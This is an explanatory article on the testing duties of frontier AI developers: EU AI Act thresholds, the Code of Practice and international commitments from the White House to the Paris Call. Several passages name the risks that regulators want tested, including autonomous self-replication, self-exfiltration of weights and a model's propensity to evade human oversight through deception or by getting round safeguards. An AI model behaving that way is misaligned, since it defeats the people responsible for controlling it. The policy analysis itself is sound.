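# Systemic-risk evaluation duties for frontier AI developers: cyber testing, misuse assessment and autonomous-replication checks

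## What a duty to evaluate is, and whom it binds

A systemic-risk evaluation is a structured examination of whether a very capable AI model could cause harm on the scale of a whole society. Governments increasingly expect one from every frontier developer, meaning any company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Before releasing a model, the company should be able to show which large-scale dangers it looked for, what its tests found, what protections it added where the risk was too high, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

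In the European Union, these duties have applied by law since 2 August 2025, under the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission (the EU's executive) has been able to examine models itself, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign it commit to identifying the risks, analysing each one and deciding whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the company must add protections and repeat the cycle. Companies must complete the full cycle at least once before the model goes on the EU market, and run lighter tests during development and after release.

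### The vocabulary of testing

A general-purpose model can do many different kinds of task competently, and other companies can build it into their own products. This definition is too loose to check quickly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

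The Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable damage to things such as health, public security or fundamental rights. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through all the products and services that companies build on the model. A model that lets thousands of unskilled people run competent cyber attacks plausibly meets this definition, while a chatbot that gives one customer bad advice does not.

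A model evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2025), gives benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a set scoring method. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and look for harmful behaviour or weak protections; the Act's term is "adversarial testing". Uplift is the extra success a person has at a harmful task with the model, compared with the best tools available without it. Suppose 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory-planning exercise using textbooks and a search engine, and 35 of another 100 do so with the model as well. The uplift is 15 percentage points, which could not be learned from the model's own score on a biology exam.

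Capability is what a model can do when testers push it to its best, and propensity is what it tends to do without being pushed. For example, being able to write working malicious code is a capability, while a tendency to slip such code into a program unasked is a propensity. Testing capability requires elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability. To test propensity, evaluators put the model in an ordinary-looking situation and watch closely what it does. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a capable model for harm, such as trained refusals, input and output filters, and checks on account holders. They affect how any test result should be interpreted, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it.

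### What a test consists of

In a simple cyber test, invented here but built from typical parts, a language model has to break into a practice server and read a secret string in a protected file. On its own the model only produces text, so the testers connect it to software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue, up to a limit on time or cost. They are therefore measuring the model together with its tools, and the same model will often score lower with worse tools.

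The model's choices vary by chance from one run to the next, so the testers run the task many times. If the model succeeds in 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.2)ᵏ, or about 89% for ten attempts. The 89% matters to an attacker who can retry without penalty, and the 20% to one who gets a single try before the defenders notice. A success rate therefore means little unless the testers also report how many attempts they allowed.

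Scoring is easy when the answer is a string that either matches or doesn't. It is much harder when the answer is a ten-page plan, because experts or another model have to mark it against a list of criteria, and markers disagree. The last step is the human baseline, in which testers give people the same task under the same conditions and record how many succeed and how long they take. A model that manages the task in an hour is worrying if a security professional needs two days, but probably not if a student with a web browser needs twenty minutes.

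### The 10²⁵ line

These tests take time and money, so someone has to decide which models need the full set. The EU first screens general-purpose models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations. Each operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. If training takes more than 10²⁵ of them, regulators presume that the model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act equates with matching or exceeding the most advanced models, and the strictest rules apply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes this threshold as the most concrete of several routes into the strictest class. Through the other main route, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

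For a standard large language model, a short formula gives the count:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is a sum. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again: two operations plus four. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

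6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

operations, 3.6 times the threshold. At that size it would have crossed the line after about 4.2 trillion tokens. The example is close to a real case: Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵. The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many models use only some of their parameters at a time, and for those N should be the number in use.

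Developers may also estimate compute from their hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would take 16,000 chips about 53 days if each chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed, figures the European Commission uses in one of its examples. Developers may use either method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not change whether the model above exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold, but it could for a model estimated at 9 × 10²⁴.

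The counting rules cover more than the main training run. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 examples counts toward the threshold. Compute spent on evaluations and red-teaming does not count, so more testing cannot push a developer over the threshold.

### Whom the duty binds

The duty falls on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. It applies wherever the company is based, and even if the company gives the model away. Open-source release brings some exemptions for ordinary general-purpose models but none for models with systemic risk. A model kept in-house may also be covered. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if, for instance, the model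 is essential to a service that the company sells in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that models kept in-house are out of scope.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which usually means before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't use safeguards such as filters to avoid classification at this stage, because those safeguards are part of what it would have to assess.

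The duty to evaluate mostly does not bind companies that adapt somebody else's model. Under the Commission's yardstick, they become providers if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for the 400-billion-parameter model would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised set of data) typically takes less than 1%, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Yet fine-tuning can remove the protections built into a model, as *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out, so a company can change how dangerous a model is without becoming a provider.

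### Why compute is an imperfect proxy for danger

The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that training compute is "an imperfect proxy" for capability. Epoch AI tried to estimate the training compute of models from their benchmark scores alone, and for models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵. An error of this size is tolerable when comparing models whose compute differs by factors of a hundred, but it is enough to put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

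Some of the slippage between training compute and ability comes from better training methods, which get more ability out of the same amount of computing. Some comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, because the EU's counting rules leave out the computing used to train the large one. Some arises after training, when a model gains ability by reasoning at greater length, producing many answers and keeping the best, or working with tools. In Ansari's example, a capability takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴, well below the EU's threshold, in a model that uses more computing on each answer. Ansari still regards compute thresholds as a useful first screen, which seems right, since the gap mainly affects which developers the duty binds. Once the duty binds a developer, the European Commission's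 Code does direct it to consider the computing available when people use the model, and the software around it.

A model's risk depends on who can use it as well as what it can do, so even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk. Two models with identical hacking skill pose different risks if one requires account checks and anyone can download the other. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute as a less direct measure of risk than capability, and concludes that regulators should use compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to define when a risky activity may go ahead.

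The threshold also covers models that are no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI had counted 33 models over it by about mid-2025, and the largest with a numerical estimate, xAI's Grok-3, was at 46 times the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens more would probably cross it within months. The Commission has the power to change the threshold, but the article reported that it had not committed to doing so, despite appeals from experts and EU governments. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

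### Testing, publishing and acting

On its own, a duty to test obliges a developer only to run evaluations and record the results. A company could meet it in full and still release the model without disclosing the results or acting on them.

Publication needs a separate rule, and the European one is weak. Developers who follow the Code must give the regulator a detailed report on each model, but CSET notes that they have to publish a summary only if the model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and only to the extent needed to assess or reduce that risk. CSET considers this a serious limit on outside scrutiny. It also means that the lack of a published result is poor evidence that a developer skipped the test.

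A duty to act ties the results to a decision. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises the Code, signatories base their "go/no-go decisions" about development, release and use on whether they deem the systemic risks acceptable. The developer chooses what counts as acceptable, but in CSET's account it must set measurable criteria in advance so that it can't relax them when a release date approaches. The Code still lets a company revise its framework if it logs what changed and why.

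### Attacks by the model and theft of the model

"Cybersecurity" has two meanings in these rules. The first concerns what the model could do to other people's systems, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software or carrying out an intrusion from start to finish. Developers examine this through model evaluation. The second concerns what outsiders or dishonest staff could do to the developer, especially by stealing the model's weights, the file of parameters that anyone with enough hardware could run. Article 55 of the Act makes protection against such theft a separate duty. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also lists safety and security mitigations under separate headings in its sample framework for developers.

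How well a company protects a model from theft is no evidence of how dangerous the model is. A company may guard its weights well and still sell access to a model that writes effective attack code, or it may leave a harmless model on an open server. The two problems overlap when a dangerous model is stolen, because the thief gets its capabilities without the filters and account checks, and can train away its refusals. They also overlap if a model copies itself out of its developer's control. The European Commission counts "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, which includes such self-copying, among the serious incidents that a provider must report.

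## How international instruments name the risks to be tested

In the summer of 2023, before the EU had rules on serious incidents, American companies accepted a list of dangers that included the risk that a model might copy itself out of its developer's control. Governments have since copied, shortened and extended that list. Most of the resulting texts are soft law, meaning published promises and recommendations that no court can enforce.

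### From the White House to the AI Act

In July 2023 seven companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among them, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they begin by promising to red-team major new models with the help of independent experts, and to give "significant attention" to five subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop or acquire
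- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- the effects of connecting models to tools and other systems, including control of physical equipment
- the capacity of models to copy themselves or "self-replicate"
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

Self-replication here is close to what testers now call autonomous replication, in which a model obtains resources, copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. The commitments covered only models that were more powerful overall than every model then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They therefore did not require a company to test a model about as powerful as GPT-4, even if the company was new to the field and had never examined such a model.

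Three months later the G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted and expanded the list in its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, dated 30 October 2023. The code keeps much of the American wording. It adds nuclear risks to the other weapons risks, completing the set known as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It also adds interference with critical infrastructure to the item on tool use, and "training other models" to the item on self-replication. The other additions are disinformation and loss of privacy, as threats to democratic values and human rights, and the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity.

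That same week, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England sought a text that far more countries could sign. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. The declaration does not mention self-replication, but it distinguishes intentional misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning a model acting in ways its developers never wanted. It also assigns frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations, but does not specify any tests.

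Both texts then went into European law. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of the EU AI Act, first gives the legislators' own account of systemic risk: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to public health, to democratic processes and to security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists risks identified by "international approaches", starting with Bletchley's phrase about misuse and control, nearly word for word, followed by the G7's Hiroshima list in its original order. The recital also repeats the G7's omission of the comma after "design" in the White House phrase about weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use". It leaves out a caveat found in both the White House and G7 lists, that cyber capabilities can be useful for defence and may belong in a product for that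 reason.

A recital helps courts and regulators interpret a law but imposes no duty. The duty to evaluate comes from Article 55 of the Act, which uses the mandatory "shall". *Recital 114*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for providers to perform the necessary evaluations "in particular" before a model first goes on the market. The Hiroshima list therefore does not by itself oblige anyone to run a self-replication test, but it makes it hard for a provider to argue that self-replication falls outside what the legislators meant by systemic risk.

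### What the Hiroshima Code asks of developers

Much of the European list came from the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct. The Code contains eleven actions, and the first four cover testing, monitoring, public reports and information sharing.

Under action 1, organisations should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a model's life, using "diverse internal and independent external testing measures" such as red-teaming. A company's own tests are therefore not enough, although the G7 did not specify how independent outside testers must be or how much access they should get. The tests should take place in secure environments, since a model that escapes its practice network during a hacking exercise may do real damage. They should also happen at "several checkpoints", in particular before deployment and before the model goes on the market. A developer might test during training, after fine-tuning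 and again with the final tools attached, and each round could reveal an ability that was absent before. Developers should also document their measures and seek to make datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that somebody can later work out how a result came about.

The Code builds on a shorter G7 text, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, which has the same eleven headings and also calls for internal and external testing. The Code added a list of dangers and references to secure environments and checkpoints.

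Most of the Code sets out what organisations "should" do, but in the passage on risks they "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". "Commit" is stronger than "should", but devoting attention is a weaker action than those the Code recommends elsewhere. A developer can devote attention to offensive cyber capabilities by testing its model on practice networks for a month, or by having one employee write a page on why the risk seems low. Governments wrote this commitment on behalf of companies. Any organisation can endorse the Code, and the commitment applies only to those that do.

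Under Action 2, organisations should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse after release, and act on what they find. The G7 encourages them to let users and outside researchers report problems, for example by paying bounties, and to keep records of reported incidents. This covers problems that testing before release cannot show, such as a way around the safeguards that thousands of users find in the first week.

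Under action 3, organisations should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The suggested contents include details of the evaluations for safety, security, societal and human-rights risks, the model's important limitations, and the results of red-teaming done to judge its "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". Nothing else in the four actions comes as close as that last phrase to tying a test to a decision. Under the White House commitments, companies also promised to publish evaluations, but those of dangerous capabilities only as far as publication would be responsible. The G7 set no such limit on publishing evaluation details, but it introduced all the contents with "for example", so a developer may omit any of them.

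Under Action 4, developers should share information with each other, governments and researchers, including evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. If one company discovers that a certain style of prompt defeats its biological filters, its competitors' filters probably have the same weakness. Developers should share information with public authorities "as appropriate", and their reporting should protect intellectual property, so a company can justify withholding information on either ground.

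The Code's preamble says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This is something like a prohibition, but it gives no way to tell when a risk has become substantial.

### Thresholds and the promise to stop

Companies took up that problem at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), recorded in AGORA, a public database of AI policies. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to explain how it chose them, and to give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It also promised to check how close its models were to those thresholds. If no mitigation could keep the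 risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company decides that it will not tolerate a model that raises novices' success rate on a dangerous laboratory-planning task by more than 10 percentage points. Its tests show an increase of 15 points. The company adds filters, has a new group of novices try to get round them, and measures an increase of 4 points, so it may release the model. If the increase had stayed at 12 points whatever the company tried, it would have had to withhold the model. Because the threshold applies to the risk that remains after mitigation, the assessment in the Seoul text covers the effectiveness of safeguards as well as the model's capabilities.

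This was a real improvement on Hiroshima because it specified in advance what a bad result should lead to. But the company sets its own threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below it. It may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. The commitments refer only to "severe risks" without listing them, so a company could set careful thresholds for weapons and cyber attack, ignore self-replication, and still fairly claim to have kept its word.

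A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU supplied some of the missing detail in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a model could pose severe risks by meaningfully helping non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons. They recognised that severe risks could also come from a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval. Earlier texts had mostly addressed capability, and propensity requires a different kind of test.

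The ministers left out cyber attack and disinformation, two of the three concerns that governments had singled out at Bletchley. China had signed the Bletchley declaration, but according to MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, it attended the ministerial meetings without joining the new agreement.

None of this reached the text of the AI Act, whose wording had long been settled when EU governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the company commitments came out. The Code of Practice brought the idea of measurable thresholds into the European system a year later.

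### Reports, a treaty and the later summits

In the Hiroshima Code, the G7 governments undertook to propose monitoring tools in consultation with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which opened a reporting framework in February 2025. Organisations answer a common questionnaire on how they carry out the Code's actions, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. Readers can compare, for instance, how two companies describe their use of outside red-teamers. The reports are less useful for judging whether a particular model is dangerous, because the questions concern an organisation's general practices and companies report on themselves.

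The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires the states that ratify it to adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures include, where appropriate, testing a system before its first use and after significant changes. The treaty does not name weapons, cyber attack or self-replication as subjects for testing. Each state may apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or deal with them by other means.

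By the February 2026 summit in India, testing for severe risks was no longer the summits' main focus. Governments had started the series to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI (TIME, 2026), but the New Delhi Declaration deals largely with economic growth, access to AI and social benefit. Although the United States and China both endorsed it, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that it contained no concrete commitments. Its typical verb is weaker than any in the earlier texts. In the version from India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments "take note of" initiatives, which they describe as voluntary.

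Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes two promises that companies made in New Delhi: to gather evidence on how people use AI at work, and to help develop datasets and benchmarks for under-represented languages and cultures. The stated aim of the second promise is to make AI work well for more people, but the benchmarks could also help test safety, since safeguards that hold in English may fail in Bengali. The Seoul ministers had already asked for test methods that take account of linguistic diversity.

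Severe risks became central again in November 2026 with the Paris Call, hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, although Google and Meta had signed at Seoul.

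The signatories focus on cyber and CBRN misuse and on risks from growing autonomy, including loss of control. Disinformation is no longer among the named risks. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluation and risk management, and publication of non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare results across models. Developers also commit to having mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use.

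The language on outside testing is much more cautious. One paragraph commits everyone to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". In the paragraph on developers' own duties, however, developers commit to supporting independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that lets no outsider test its models before release could agree to that wording without changing its practice.

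Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for international standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models. Pandey's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026) reports that the UK backed global standards, while the US opposed new international governance structures.

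Two months later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). So far this is a request, and it leaves negotiators to decide which risks to test for.

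### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Risks named | Verb | When to test | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biological, chemical and radiological; cyber; tool use; self-replication; bias | "commit" | Before major public releases | Voluntary |
| Hiroshima Code, October 2023 | CBRN; offensive cyber; tool use and infrastructure; self-replication; bias; disinformation and privacy; chain reactions | "should"; "commit" for the named risks | Several checkpoints, in particular before deployment | Voluntary |
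| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Cyber; biotechnology; disinformation; misuse and loss of control in general | "affirm", "resolve" | No fixed point | Political declaration |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | "Severe risks", with no list | "will"; "commit" not to proceed | Before deployment; before and during training "as appropriate" | Voluntary |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; evading oversight; autonomous replication | "recognize", "plan" | No fixed point | Political declaration |
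| EU AI Act, 2024 | Recital 110: the Hiroshima list, plus misuse and loss of control | "should" in recitals; "shall" in Article 55 | In particular before first placing on the market | Articles bind providers; recitals guide interpretation |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | "shall" | Before first use and after significant changes, where appropriate | Binds states that ratify |
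| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Security and trustworthiness in general | "take note" | None | Voluntary |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Cyber; CBRN; loss of control | "commit" | Across the model's life | Voluntary |

The Council of Europe's treaty binds states but contains little that would help an engineer design a test. The Seoul company commitments contain the clearest rule about what must follow from a bad result, although they are not legally binding. The dangers listed also vary from text to text. Every text that lists specific misuses includes some form of biological danger, but only some include disinformation, perhaps because governments disagree more about what counts as disinformation than about what counts as a nerve agent.

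### Whether voluntary commitments work

Critics of soft law can point to the Paris Call, which has no shared risk limits. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power. Critics also argue more generally that companies sign commitments that they already meet or that are too vague to break, and that governments then treat the signatures as an achievement and put off legislation.

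Few people defended the 2023 commitments as permanent. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step that must lead to binding regulation. The White House presented them in the same way, and the companies intended them to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, so it is fair to judge them partly by whether law followed.

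Soft law has influenced EU regulation, and the best evidence is recital 110 of the EU AI Act. In less than a year, a phrase about self-replicating models went from a list of voluntary US commitments to the G7 and then into the text of the Act. The idea of setting thresholds in advance took a similar path from Seoul into the Code of Practice.

The international texts gave the AI Act's drafters an agreed vocabulary for general-purpose models when they needed one quickly, but the EU would have had an AI law without them. The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the White House commitments. Where no legislature was already at work, the vocabulary did not produce a law by itself. Three years after describing voluntary promises as a first step, the US federal government was still relying on them, in the White House Accord of September 2026.

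Soft law has a patchier record of restraining companies in the meantime. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI had published only a draft by then and did not finish it until August. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model and published the accompanying safety information about three weeks later. It is arguable whether that broke the 2023 promise to report on every significant release, because the promise has no deadline and does not define a release. Such vague wording gives a company more freedom in deciding what to do and makes it harder to show that the company broke its promise.

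The promises had some effect even in these cases. xAI did produce a framework, and outsiders could call it late only because it had a deadline. Commitments with a deadline and a visible product seem to work tolerably well without a court to enforce them, but nobody can check whether a developer has kept a promise to "devote attention" to a danger.

Governments, like companies, have also been late. At Seoul, ministers aimed to develop proposals on shared thresholds for severe risk before the February 2025 summit. In November 2026, 21 months later, the signatories in Paris were still promising to establish a common framework.

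## Testing duties in law: the European Union, the United States, China and South Korea

Of these four jurisdictions, only the EU has both a law in force that requires developers to test for society-wide dangers and detailed official guidance on how to do it. South Korea requires developers to assess risks but leaves the method largely to them. In the US, the federal government relies on promises from developers, while California mainly requires them to publish what they have done, as New York will from January 2027. China requires tests of the content chatbots produce, but its guidance on frontier dangers is voluntary.

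### Article 55, point by point

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk has four duties:

- (a) to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing
- (b) to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use
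- (c) to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay
- (d) to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on

The standard in point (a) moves with the state of the art, so tests that met it in 2025 may fall short a year later even if the text of the law does not change. Point (b) is wider, because assessing risk also takes information that no test of the model alone can provide, such as how many criminals would want to use it or how quickly hospitals repair their software. Point (b) also requires providers to act on what they find, which point (a) does not.

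The EU AI Act's *Article 55* lets providers choose how to show that they have met these duties. They can follow an approved code of practice or a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Code of Practice is the most detailed of these routes, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

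### One model's path through the Code

Suppose a company that has signed the Code sells a chatbot in the EU and is training a more capable model for it, using 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The company notifies the Commission that the model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold. Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release, it must have a Safety and Security Framework in place, a document that explains how it manages systemic risk. The framework includes the company's risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability at which it has promised stronger protections, and an estimate of when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, sees the framework without redactions, so it gets some warning of such models.

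While training continues, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen and justified in the framework. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or the model's release to a new group of users or connection to a new tool. This company might run automated hacking and biology tests after every 10²⁵ operations, five times in all, and again when its own engineers start using the model. These tests don't have to meet the Code's quality standards for full evaluations, so they can take less work and be run often. If the hacking score doubles between the third and fourth rounds, the company can widen its testing or begin the full assessment early.

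The company must complete a full assessment before release, starting by identifying risks. It considers five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. From these it lists the dangers that the model might pose, taking account of incidents and near misses with similar models, and decides which are systemic. The features that favour listing a danger include the speed at which it could unfold, the difficulty of reversing it and the ability of a few people to do disproportionate damage. The company must list four risks, including cyber offence, whatever it concludes.

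The company then writes scenarios for each risk. In one, a criminal group with little technical skill uses the model to find flaws in software that hundreds of hospitals run and to write code that exploits those flaws.

The company's analysis of that scenario has five elements, which the European Commission allows to overlap:

- **Outside information.** The company gathers facts that don't depend on its model, through literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts or the public. Here it would want to know how often criminals attack hospitals already and what tools they can buy.
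- **Model evaluations.** It tests the model with methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find abilities nobody thought to put on the list.
- **Risk modelling.** It traces the steps from the model to the harm. The group has to find a flaw, write working code, get into a network, avoid detection and extort money. A model that helps greatly with the first two steps may make little difference if the group always fails at the third.
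- **Risk estimation.** It estimates how probable and how severe the harm is.
- **Monitoring after release.** It watches for signs of harm in use, for example by collecting user reports, paying bounties for bugs and checking known malware. The new model has no users yet, but the company can learn from what people did with the old one.

Some invented numbers show how the elements combine. Suppose 40 groups a year attempt this attack in Europe, 2% succeed, and each success costs €50 million. The expected loss is

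40 × 0.02 × €50 million = €40 million a year.

If evaluations suggest that the model would raise the success rate to 5%, the expected loss rises to €100 million. If the easier attack also attracts 60 more groups, the expected loss rises to 100 × 0.05 × €50 million, or €250 million. The evaluations help estimate only the success rate, and only roughly, because a practice network differs from a real hospital's. Estimating the number of groups requires outside information and a good deal of judgement.

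Companies may rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical" instead of calculating a figure for it. This is reasonable where the figures would be guesses, but it makes ratings hard to compare across companies.

Next the company decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable under criteria it set beforehand, with a margin for error. If the cyber risk is unacceptable, the company might restrict advanced security work to customers whose identity it has checked, filter the model's outputs and train the model to refuse certain requests. These safeguards have to hold up when people try to defeat them.

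The company then repeats the whole assessment, starting with risk identification and reusing whatever remains valid. Repeating only the failed test would not be enough, because a mitigation can cause new problems. For example, according to the Code, training a model on samples of bad behaviour may make later instances of that behaviour harder to spot.

The company must give the AI Office access to a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the company justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and names the foreseeable conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its fullest ability. For each relevant evaluation, it includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection keeps the company from picking the most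 reassuring transcripts, and readers of the samples may notice that the model failed a task only because a tool was broken.

The company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. It may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company has already supplied an interim report with its main reasons. It must generally update the report for its most capable models every six months.

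The Code also lets a company skip some duties, including outside evaluation of a given risk, if the new model scores no higher than an older "safe reference model" on simple benchmarks and the company foresees no new scenarios or other reason for that risk to be greater. Any model on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference, provided that the company knows the model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A new model may therefore be excused from part of an assessment that its reference model never went through.

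### Who has signed

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the Commission updates as companies sign, lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as it had said it would in a statement reported in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It must therefore show in some other way that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules, but it has made the same testing commitments as the others.

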